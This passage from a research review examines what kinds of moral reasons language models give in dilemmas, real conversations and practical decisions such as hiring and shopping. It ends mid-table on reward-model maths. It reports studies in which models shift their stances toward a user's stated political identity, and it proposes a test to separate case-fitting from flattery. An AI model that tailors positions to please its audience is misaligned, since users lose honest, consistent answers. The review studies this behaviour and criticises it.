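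The scores also depend on how the experts worded their criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the larger set and found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After two models rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar did not analyse the five frameworks separately, but the rise of about 18 points is twice the gap between the best and worst framework in the models' reasoning. If the criteria for Gauthier were narrower than those for Kant, that alone could produce the ranking.

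Even so, Gauthier's bargaining for mutual benefit is the closest of the five to the market register, so its low score is a reason to test whether models are also less fluent with market reasons in ordinary decisions.

### Reasons that trolley cases leave out

The MoralLens list has no rationale for price or tradition. The team compiled it from answers about car crashes, which involve no purchase and no custom about whom a car should hit. Heinz's dilemma includes a price, but mainly as the obstacle to saving a life. When pressed, all eight models tested by Neuman and colleagues approved of the theft, typically because life matters more than property. The chemist charges an extreme markup and Heinz has no lawful option left, so hardly anyone would defend the price. Efficiency was more relevant in the lifeboat dilemma. Several models left behind the artist or the grandmother because the others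 had more useful survival skills, which is close to an industrial reason.

Models occasionally give other kinds of reasons, which the labelling scheme can miss. One sample answer in MoralLens chooses an elderly woman over an elderly man because "historically, there may be a societal inclination to prioritize women". This is an appeal to tradition, but the judge labelled the answer with future contributions and dependents, which the answer also mentions. Another answer, about five men and five homeless people, suggests favouring the group with higher social standing, but the judge labelled it with random choice and saving the underprivileged. The scheme has an "Other" label, but the judge was supposed to use it only when no listed rationale applied, so an unlisted reason goes unrecorded whenever the answer also gives a listed one.

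The orders of worth are also a poor fit for decisions about who lives, because they allow only provisional rankings. A council can tell Riverside's staff that a busier branch would have stayed open, but people killed in a crash have no later chance to be ranked differently. Many people would reject a market or fame reason for such a decision as indecent, even if they would accept one about a library. If models avoid those reasons in trolley cases, their answers may simply reflect the same sense of decency.

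Zhu and Lazar provide a rare count from more varied scenarios, including business and education. They had 11 models write their own criteria for MoReBench cases and looked for considerations that appeared only in the human list or only in the model's. Effects on careers, money or reputation made up 152 of the 2,542 human-only considerations (6%) and 85 of the 5,748 model-only ones (1.5%). This hints that models overlook such effects more often than philosophers do. But Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 cases because these had many human-only considerations, and one human criterion can count up to 11 times, once for each model that missed it. The category also combines market and fame reasons, and the count excludes considerations found in both lists. And a philosopher who notes that a whistleblower may lose her job is listing a harm to weigh, not arguing that a decision is right because it is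 profitable.

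## Everyday dilemmas, other languages and different audiences

Many people ask chatbots about quarrels with partners, relatives and flatmates, while few will ever have to decide whom a car should hit. These quarrels vary far more than trolley cases do, and the people who describe them differ in language and politics. If these differences change the reasons a model gives, a count of those reasons based on one set of English questions may not hold for another set.

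### People and models on the same quarrels

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Others reply with a verdict and usually a reason, which gives researchers a large supply of human justifications. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used posts from the second half of 2024. Because models train on Reddit, the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Ten models then judged each dilemma repeatedly and wrote a short rationale each time.

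A classifier listed the values in every rationale from both people and models. It produced 3,783 different expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". The team used a clustering program and five human reviewers to group these into 60 values.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
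| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Responsibility | 3.2% | Not in top ten |
| Freedom | Not in top ten | 2.1% |
| Each group's own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models and people share nine of their top ten values, but the models rely on them much more heavily. Part of the gap may come from how they were compared. About 32 people commented on each dilemma, and a single person who judged all 1,618 would probably repeat the same values too. The commenters had also read the original post in full, while the models read a neutral retelling.

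Of the values that people in the paper mention more than models do, inclusivity shows the largest difference, with people mentioning it 41% more. But values outside the top ten make up about 65% of people's mentions and only 18% of the models', a ratio of about 3.5. These figures are easiest to reconcile if the 41% compares raw counts and models name at least two and a half times as many values per rationale as people do. In that case, models mention the rarer values only somewhat less often than people do, but add autonomy, care and well-being to a great many answers.

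The same data give a rough idea of how much the reasons depend on the dilemma. Russo and colleagues measured the entropy of values within each dilemma, scaled so that 1 means all values are equally common. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The shares in the table imply that the entropy over all dilemmas together was at least 0.90 for people and at most 0.71 for models. The difference between the overall figure and the average within dilemmas reflects how much the mix of values changes from one dilemma to the next. It is at least 0.33 for people and at most 0.25 for models, so people seem to fit their reasons to the case more closely. This is only suggestive, because it assumes that the team scaled every entropy to the full list of 60 values, and because having so few comments per dilemma makes the figure within dilemmas too low, especially for people.

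These values don't fit the orders of worth well. Neither autonomy, which models favour most, nor care has its own register. The values in the published lists closest to industrial and market reasons are convenience and prosperity, which people mentioned 19% and 12% more often than models did. This hints that models give such reasons less often than people do, though neither value is central to most family quarrels.

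The models can produce a wider range of values when prompted. When the team added values to the prompt, drawn at random from those people typically use on the topic, the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared seven models on more than 10,000 of these posts and found that the models also differed substantially from each other in both judgments and explanations. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the same researchers looked more closely at the models' reasons. They had pairs of models debate who was to blame in 1,000 posts, chosen because commenters disagreed strongly about them. A model judge labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values.

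GPT-4.1 more often cited personal autonomy, honest communication, and consent and personal boundaries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often cited constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence, and Gemini 2.0 Flash also favoured empathetic communication. These differences may mainly reflect different verdicts, because the comparison did not hold the verdict constant. GPT-4.1 sided with the narrator in about 80% of its opening verdicts, while the other two did so in just over half. A response that sides with the narrator is likely to cite her right to set boundaries, while one that faults her is likely to include advice on how she should have raised the matter.

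The debates support this suspicion. The researchers measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values they share by the number of values that appear in either. Overlap was higher when two models agreed on the verdict, at about 0.4 to 0.5. It rose by 30 to 60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended with consensus, compared with 6 to 17% in debates that never reached consensus.

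The labels are too noisy to support finer conclusions. On 100 explanations, the overlap between the model judge's labels and a human coder's was only 0.53. The labels for two different models that agreed on a verdict were therefore almost as similar as two coders' labels for the same text.

### The same questions in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, but analysed the explanations of only one, Qwen-3.5-27B. It scored each sentence by averaging the probabilities that a translated moral foundations dictionary gives for the listed words in it. For example, a sentence with two listed words, at care probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, would have a care score of 0.20.

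Care stayed fairly level through the explanations in every language. Fairness was strongest in English and rose further in the last sentences, while several foundations fell sharply near the end in Arabic and Russian. Only long explanations have late sentences, so the results for the endings come from fewer texts. Hindi's low scores probably don't come from an unusually bad translation of the dictionary, because when the team translated each word list back into English, the Hindi list was the closest to the original (similarity 0.81) and the Arabic list was the least close (0.68).

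A model judge also scored the explanations on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in five languages, from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 0.38, and care ethics was also prominent. To check the judge, an expert scored 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations. The judge's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the Hindi result is less certain.

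The high level of utilitarianism means little by itself, because several prompts named a moral theory. One described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and another defined deontology in terms of duties and rules. Differences between languages are more informative, because every language had the same sets of questions.

Language affected the models' decisions more than it affected their frameworks. On questions that native speakers had written and judged, the models' agreement with those speakers ranged from an F1 of 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers conclude that models apply much the same moral ideas in every language. But the register can change even when the framework is the same. One question asks whether it is reasonable to stop exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because she overworked herself. The explanation in English was that this is reasonable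 because overwork is a fair and relevant factor, which is close to a civic reason. The explanation in Russian was that it is reasonable because such a break might mean that the trainer works inefficiently, which is an industrial reason.

Models show little sign of reflecting the values of each language's speakers. The researchers tested whether the moral foundations scores of the people who had judged the native-language questions predicted the models' choices. Care scores did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and no foundation's scores predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

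The team also searched the training data of another model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that matched its English explanations. Pretraining text supplied 96.4% of the matching documents, and data from supervised fine-tuning and preference training supplied 2.8%. This is weak evidence about where the reasons came from, because there is so much more pretraining text that it would supply most matches anyway, and only about 3% of the words in the explanations matched.

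### When the culprit is a friend

Domestic reasons should be easiest to find in dilemmas about friends and family. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), someone witnesses a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. Six models answered three questions about each case: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? The researchers then counted the words in the models' reasons that appear in a moral foundations dictionary.

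The models chose to report the crime in more than 90% of cases on average when asked what was right or what they would do themselves, but when asked what people do, they predicted a report only about half the time. Closer relationships made reporting less likely under all three questions. They also increased the share of moral words that were about loyalty, steeply in the predictions about people but much less in the models' own decisions.

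OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, was asked about a best friend who burgles a house. It said that reporting the friend was right because of property rights, safety and justice, and that personal relationships should not outweigh the responsibility to act. But it then predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. None of the moral words in the first answer were about loyalty, compared with two thirds in the second.

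The word counts are rough because explanations average fewer than six moral words, and "family" counts as loyalty even in a sentence that rejects family ties as an excuse. A trained classifier found the same general pattern, so it is less likely that the word list alone produced it.

The more important limitation is that the reasons a model gives when predicting people's behaviour don't justify that behaviour. When o3-mini mentions loyalty to explain why people stay silent, it is describing a cause, and its other answer rejects loyalty as an excuse. The models can therefore write fluently about domestic reasons but seldom rely on them in their own decisions. However, crimes are a hard test for such reasons. Family ties would be a stronger reason in deciding whom to lend money to or who should inherit a house.

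### The same quarrel told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) kept each quarrel the same and changed how the narrator told it. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 2,939 forum posts in 11 ways, and four models judged every version. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the post as a neutral first-person or third-person story changed 24.3%.

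Other edits added a sentence about how the narrator saw the quarrel. Claims by the narrator to be right raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points, whereas models that simply agreed with whoever was speaking should have given them more support. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. He originally asked whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the edited post instead read "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Their explanations now described him as paternalistic or judgmental, or cited her autonomy. The edit changed which reason the models emphasised, even though her right to choose her own drink had been just as relevant before.

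Another experiment in the same study points the other way. In the main tests, the prompt described a post and asked for a verdict from a fixed list. On a smaller sample, balanced across types of verdict, the researchers gave the models only the narrator's text. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Removing the instructions also changed the audience, because the model was now replying to the narrator instead of reporting on her to someone else.

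Some of this fall may come from the labelling. A model judge sorted free-form advice into verdicts and labelled 21% of the answers on unaltered posts "no verdict", a label it used more readily than the human coders did. But even if all those answers had blamed the narrator, the total would be only about 30%, well below 38.2%. Models therefore seem gentler with narrators who will read the answer. People are too, and a friend who suggests an apology without giving a verdict is not necessarily being dishonest.

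The study measured only how confident the explanations sounded, based on words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", so it does not show whether the gentler answers also used different kinds of reasons. Third-person retellings produced the largest change, a net gain of 0.082 confident words per 100. Few readers would notice this difference, which is about one extra confident word in every 1,200 words.

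### The politics of the person asking

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was an early test of whether political identity changes a model's moral reasons. It prompted GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT, a family of open models, to reason about moral questions as a liberal or a conservative. On the project page, Simmons reports that conservative prompts made the models more likely to use the "binding" moral foundations, which are loyalty, authority and sanctity. A few words in the prompt were enough to change the kinds of reasons the models gave. But the models were playing an assigned role, so this result doesn't show that they would change their reasons to please a conservative user.

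Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, assigned the identity to the user instead. They tested ten models on ten disputed political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. When a short biography described the user as liberal, every model with enough data moved its stance in the liberal direction, and a conservative biography had the opposite effect. The user's stated ideology mattered much more than their race, gender, age or education.

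Swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", also reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Loaded premises seemed to matter more than loaded terms, shifting answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74. In the multiple-choice version, however, a model that agreed with everything would also produce a shift. If it answers 4 both to a claim in favour of immigration and to a claim against it, the second answer is reverse-scored as a 2, so the model appears to have moved two points even though it agreed with both claims.

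This is the clearest evidence that models tell different audiences different things, because a user's ideology has no bearing on the merits of an immigration policy. But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the models' stances and did not classify their reasons, so a model that changed sides may have appealed to fairness both times.

### Fitting the case or pleasing the reader

Models' reasons may seem more varied in everyday dilemmas than in classic ones partly because they are sorted into different categories. In classic dilemmas, 86% of models' answers reached Kohlberg's two highest stages, but one stage can cover different reasons. For example, a judge could put both an appeal to a girlfriend's autonomy and an appeal to a flatmate's right to be consulted at stage 5. Everyday answers are also fairly uniform when sorted more finely by value, since autonomy, care and well-being alone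 make up 46% of the values that models mention. Coders could determine how much the categories matter by scoring one set of everyday explanations both by stage and by value.

People also give different kinds of reasons in different situations, as Boltanski and Thévenot's engineer does, so variation alone isn't a fault. But a model may change its reasons when only the listener has changed, which is more worrying.

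The existing experiments don't consistently support either reading. Narrators who defended themselves got more blame, which is evidence against simple flattery. The experiments with liberal and conservative biographies are evidence for flattery, at least in the positions models take. The loyalty experiment suggests that models may adapt too little to the case, if family ties sometimes justify a decision.

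A better test would vary the facts and the listener separately. In the library example, Riverside's site could be worth two million pounds in half the prompts and fifty thousand in the other half. In each half, some users could say they are estate agents and the rest that they are union organisers. Every prompt would state that the council has closed Riverside and ask only for a justification, because a different decision would bring different reasons. If the model adapts to the case, it should give fewer market reasons when the site is worth less, and equally many to both kinds of user. It should give more of them to estate agents at either price if it is trying to please the user.

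The model might still have a legitimate reason to answer the two users differently, because a good adviser may choose the sound argument that a listener will find easiest to follow. Further prompts could therefore state that both users will read the same answer, in line with Boltanski and Thévenot's requirement that a speaker could stand by a justification in front of anyone. If the model was only choosing among arguments it would give to either user, the joint answer should include both the market reason and the civic one. If it drops the market reason, or argues against it, once the union organiser is also reading, then it was telling the estate agent what he wanted to hear.

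## Reasons and values in real conversations and workplace decisions

Researchers chose the questions in the studies of dilemmas, and most were about blame or whom to save. People who use chatbots at work or at home ask their own questions, many of them practical, such as how to word a job advertisement or whether to accept an offer. Reasons about efficiency, price and reputation ought to be more common in these conversations. However, the largest study of them counted values instead of reasons, which affects how to interpret almost every number in it.

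### How Anthropic counted Claude's values

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, which their employer, Anthropic, develops. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Of these, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required, from level 1 ("What's the capital of France?") to level 4 ("Should I become a vegetarian?"). The team kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) rated level 3 or 4.

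Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in the assistant's messages, using labels of one to four words. Its instructions were to include values that the assistant endorsed, introduced or promoted, and any it implied by redirecting a request. Suppose a user complains that her job isn't the one she signed up for. The label might be "personal agency" if Claude suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the mismatch to build new skills.

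This produced 3,307 different values, with about four mentions per conversation. A clustering program and a Claude model sorted the values into larger and larger groups, ending with five at the top level, and the researchers edited the groups' names.

| Group | What it covers | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | Efficiency, quality, use of resources | 31.4% |
| Epistemic | Logic, precision, learning | 22.2% |
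| Social | Respect, community, relationships | 21.4% |
| Protective | Safety, security, preventing harm | 13.9% |
| Personal | Authenticity, autonomy, personal growth | 11.1% |

Six reviewers checked the labels for 80 conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and judged the labels correct in 79 of them (98.8%). The check was lenient because reviewers looked at Claude's list and decided whether it covered the values they would have named, so two rather different lists for the same conversation could both have passed. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Independent labelling is a harder test, and the human and model labels that Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared overlapped only moderately.

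### Values that are not reasons

Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, whether or not the response mentions it. This covers much more than the reasons given for a decision. In one of their examples, a user asks for proof that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant replies that some scholars object to the speculation and uncertainty involved, while others accept the trade as legitimate business. Claude labeled the values in this conversation as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. These labels describe how the assistant handled the question and include none of the scholars' reasons for or against trading.

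In another example, a user wants a shorter title for an artificial cake on a shopping website. The labels include "efficiency" and "clarity" because the new title has fewer words. A reader who saw only the "efficiency" label might think Claude had defended something as efficient.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen dealt with this breadth when they reused the list for forum quarrels by telling their model judge to pick only values used in "determining fault". *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) gives independent evidence that such lists tend to include many qualities of a good answer. It identified nine values in conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, including clarity, coherence, courtesy and helpfulness. None of these four would tell a user why one career is better than another.

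The table below sorts Claude's ten most common values into the orders of worth. The sorting is illustrative and does not come from Huang and colleagues. The percentages are shares of conversations, so they can add up to more than 100%.

| Value | Share of conversations | Nearest order of worth |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | None |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | Industrial, loosely |
| Transparency | 17.4% | None, or civic if someone owes the public an account |
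| Clarity | 16.6% | None |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | Industrial, loosely |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | Industrial |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | Industrial |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | Inspired, loosely |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | Industrial, loosely |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | Industrial, loosely |

Six of the ten values in the table look industrial, one roughly fits the inspired register, and three fit no register. None fits the domestic, market or fame registers. The six industrial values account for about 49% of the mentions in the table, but this count is generous because professionalism, thoroughness, rigor and accuracy may describe only how carefully Claude answered, regardless of what it recommended. If only efficiency and technical excellence count, the industrial share drops to about 10%, and the cake title shows that even "efficiency" can refer to style.

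The ten values also make up only about 31% of all mentions. Rarer values include "filial piety", which would count as domestic. Anthropic has published the frequency of every value, so anyone could sort the whole list, but nobody can tell from a label whether the value served as a reason.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, raise another doubt about value labels. They showed people texts from two existing datasets and asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts. If a label is right, people who hold that value should tend to rate the text as more similar. Only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other matched their labels. This mismatch matters less for registers, because a sentence can appeal to tradition even if traditional people dislike it. But it is a good reason not to treat a label on Claude's text as evidence that Claude holds that value.

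Han and colleagues also had 44 models rate answers to questions that people had asked chatbots, forums and an advice column. The models put less weight on tradition, power and achievement than on benevolence, security and self-direction. These ratings are consistent with the absence of domestic, market and fame reasons from the top ten, because tradition and power are the Schwartz values closest to those reasons.

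### Stated values and refusals

Huang and colleagues also ran a stricter extraction that counted only values Claude stated outright. With the original prompt, they found some value in at least 97% of conversations, regardless of how Claude responded to the user. Stated values were much less common, and how often they appeared depended on whether Claude supported or resisted what the user seemed to care about.

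| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations | Of these, share with a stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 59.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 56.9% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 35.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 84.1% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 74.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% | 36.9% |

About 52% of the conversations contained a stated value. The mix of values also changed. Professionalism fell from 22.9% of conversations to 0.9%, helpfulness from 23.4% to 2.5%, and efficiency from 6.6% to 1.0%, while honesty and preventing harm became more prominent. Part of this change comes from the stricter prompt, which told the labelling model to ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism. Even so, there is much less evidence of an "industrial" Claude in the values it states outright.

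A stated value is closer to a justification, but it often justifies Claude's own behaviour. In the researchers' example, Claude explains that it offers several perspectives because balanced information helps people make informed decisions. That is a reason for answering in a certain way, and it would not help a council choose between Hill Street and Riverside.

Values and reasons are closest in refusals, because Claude is then defending its own decision. Claude mostly resisted strongly when users wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content, and it typically responded with values such as "ethical boundaries" and "harm prevention". Huang and colleagues suggest that such moments may reveal the model's core priorities more clearly. A simpler explanation is that Claude usually needs to give a reason for refusing but not for helping. Resistance and reframing together occur in only about a fifth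 of the conversations with a stated value, so a study based on refusals would miss most of those conversations.

Refusals can also give a false impression of Claude's attitude to a type of reason. Claude tended to resist users who valued "financial gain", but this may not reflect hostility to market reasons. Huang and colleagues suspect that many of these users wanted to make money by gambling, because the odds of Claude expressing "responsible gambling" were 490 times higher when it mildly resisted than in its other responses.

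### What users bring to the numbers

Conversations like these show how people really use a model, which no set of test questions can do. But users choose the topics, so differences between models can reflect what people use them for. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but people used Opus for different things, especially academic papers and fiction. When Huang and colleagues compared the models on two kinds of task, using their main sample to stand in for 3.5 Sonnet, the order reversed.

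| Strong resistance | Main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is similar. This holds for its strong support for users' values in creative writing (58.7%, against about 40% for the others), but these figures don't support it for resistance. Differences in what users ask could also distort a comparison of registers. If one model's users ask about budgets and another's ask about weddings, the first model will give more market reasons even if the models are identical.

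Users also supply some of the values directly. When Claude supported a value that the user had displayed, it expressed the same value about 20% of the time. Users had stated efficiency, a clearly industrial value, in about a seventh of the conversations where Claude expressed it, and had stated no value at all in about half. Repeating users' stated values therefore can't explain most of Claude's appeals to efficiency, although a request for a shorter text implies that value without naming it.

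The data also come from one developer's chat service, so they exclude software that other companies build on Claude, such as automated systems that screen job applicants. Because Claude labelled its own conversations, the labels may reflect its biases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to see helpfulness, the most common value on the list. Privacy rules prevent outsiders from relabelling the original conversations, but the labelling prompts are public, so a researcher could run them with another developer's model on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

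### Claude in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* extended the work to newer models. It covers 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339, had a Claude model mark each as present or absent in each conversation, and used a statistical method to find values that often occur together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values, which addresses at least part of the problem in the Opus comparison.

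The analysis produced four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious than average, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 more deferential. If positions on this axis follow bell curves, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. The difference is real but would be hard to notice in a single conversation.

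Claude's expressed values also varied by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that Claude's feedback on a business plan could therefore leave a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker with different ideas of how good the plan is. The company does not know which parts of the training data cause these differences.

The axes don't measure registers. Optimization, results orientation and efficiency all sound industrial, but the first two belong to the execution end of one axis and efficiency belongs to the rigor end of another. The axes also capture only what varies between conversations, so they wouldn't show civic reasons if these appeared in nearly every answer.

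The Decoder's news article about the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, describes several limits. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a Claude model was again evaluating Claude models. Anthropic tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out that the labelling depends on language. The profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions of the models, but The Decoder points out that this isn't an independent check.

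Surveys make models of this generation look much more uniform. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the survey answers of 106 models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with those of about 95,000 people. The models clustered tightly, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any single country. Claude's values probably look more diverse in real conversations partly because novelists, programmers and gamblers ask it different questions.

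### Hiring, medicine and shopping

Few studies classify the reasons that models write when they make practical decisions. This is a serious gap, because market, efficiency and reputation reasons should be common in hiring, lending and purchasing. Most researchers record only the decision, or analyze the explanation for something other than the kind of reason it gives. In the study of Spanish and German social budgets, the models justified policy decisions, but the published comparison is based on word counts. No study appears to have classified the written reasons for decisions about loans or welfare benefits.

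Hiring studies have produced many written rationales that can be used to study the reasons models give. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 résumés into twelve versions, male and female for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The candidate's jobs, schooling and skills stayed the same, while names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases changed. Five models read each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Each time, they estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short rationale, so the design called for about 298,000 rationales. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

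Keita and colleagues coded the rationales for words about warmth, agency and competence. Rationales for the female versions of the résumés had more warmth words and fewer agency words, mostly because the models followed descriptions already in the résumés, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. These codes don't distinguish kinds of reasons, since a recruiter can recommend both an empathetic manager and a decisive one because they will run a team well. All but one résumé had "Company Name" in place of the employers' names, so the models couldn't recommend candidates with those résumés for having worked at a famous firm.

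Other hiring studies use explanations for different purposes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares prompts with and without a request for a two- or three-sentence explanation, to test whether explaining first changes the bias in a model's verdicts. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether different groups get equally detailed and respectful explanations. In its opening example, a system rejects two equally qualified applicants. One explanation recommends reconsidering the applicant once a gap is addressed, and the other curtly says the applicant doesn't meet the requirements. The first is much kinder, but both appeal to qualifications, so counting registers would not distinguish them.

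*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses data from a large European freelance marketplace to give a model the role of recruiter, then infers from its choices how much weight it puts on factors such as wages and competence. This could reveal that price influenced a decision, but the model might still justify that decision by the freelancer's skills.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about rare diseases. Each case offered two medically defensible options that favoured different principles: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm or justice. All the models favoured justice most. The researchers divided justice into four ideas: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally and producing the most total benefit. The models strongly preferred sharing equally to helping those in greatest need.

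This is the closest to a civic leaning in a practical decision, and the four-way split is useful because maximizing total benefit is closer to an industrial reason than a civic one. But Zhao and colleagues coded the options, so the models' reasons remain unknown. A model could choose equal shares because every patient has the same claim, or because a fixed rule is quick to administer.

They also report that models favoured justice when a committee decided, but moved towards the patient's benefit when clinicians decided and towards autonomy when patients did. This looks like the adaptation to a setting that Boltanski and Thévenot describe. However, the researchers identified the decision-maker in each case after the cases were written, so committees may have appeared more often in cases about scarce resources, where justice is the natural concern.

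Shopping studies come closest to classifying practical reasons. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop, in over 80,000 trials. The researchers varied the prices and ratings and added messages such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from experts. Each model wrote out its thinking before acting. A model judge then recorded whether this text mentioned the price, the rating, an added message or something else, and which factor decided the choice.

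Some of these codes match registers fairly well, since a low price is a market reason and a high rating is close to fame. But the code for added messages combines several registers. An expert's recommendation is arguably an industrial reason, "best seller" is a fame reason, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a market reason. Cherep and colleagues would need to code each type of message separately to show which register the models relied on. These are also working notes, so they may differ from what a model would tell a customer who asked why it bought the more expensive kettle.

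Price and reputation can strongly affect models' choices. In a comparison group of 30 people, a lower price raised the chance of choosing a product by 9.4 percentage points, and a higher rating raised it by 5. For models, the largest effect of such cues was more than 90 points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also studies how shopping agents respond to price, ratings, reviews and promotions. These considerations are missing from the most common values in Claude's conversations, perhaps because few users ask Claude to choose a product, or because models don't mention them when explaining their choices.

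*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) provides the clearest hint of an industrial lean in models' own words. Researchers had models play customers who tried out an AI shopping assistant and then gave written feedback. The feedback mostly praised efficiency and structure, and it was less varied than people's accounts. The shopping setting could explain the praise for efficiency, but not why people's accounts were more varied.

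## What preference data and reward models favour

In theory, preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in a chatbot, as the earlier example of civic and market reasons showed. The size of the effect depends on how strictly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting version, and on how often that version already gave the preferred kind of reason. The same is true if the developer replaces the raters with a model judge that follows written principles.

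### How a 55% preference can become 88%

The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores is called the *Bradley-Terry model*. Written as a probability, with r for an answer's score, it is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Suppose two answers both recommend closing Riverside and are equally long, polite and clear, but one gives the civic reason and the other the industrial one, loans per staff hour. If raters choose the civic answer 55% of the time, the best-fitting score for that answer is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

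When the developer trains the chatbot on these scores, the penalty for drifting from its starting version is β times the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers that the new model gives. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the average score minus this penalty. This requires r − β × ln(new probability / starting probability) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

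new probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the same result, although their β is the inverse of this one. With only two answers, Z cancels out, and training multiplies the odds of the civic answer by e^(0.20/β).

| Civic share before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
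|---|---|---|
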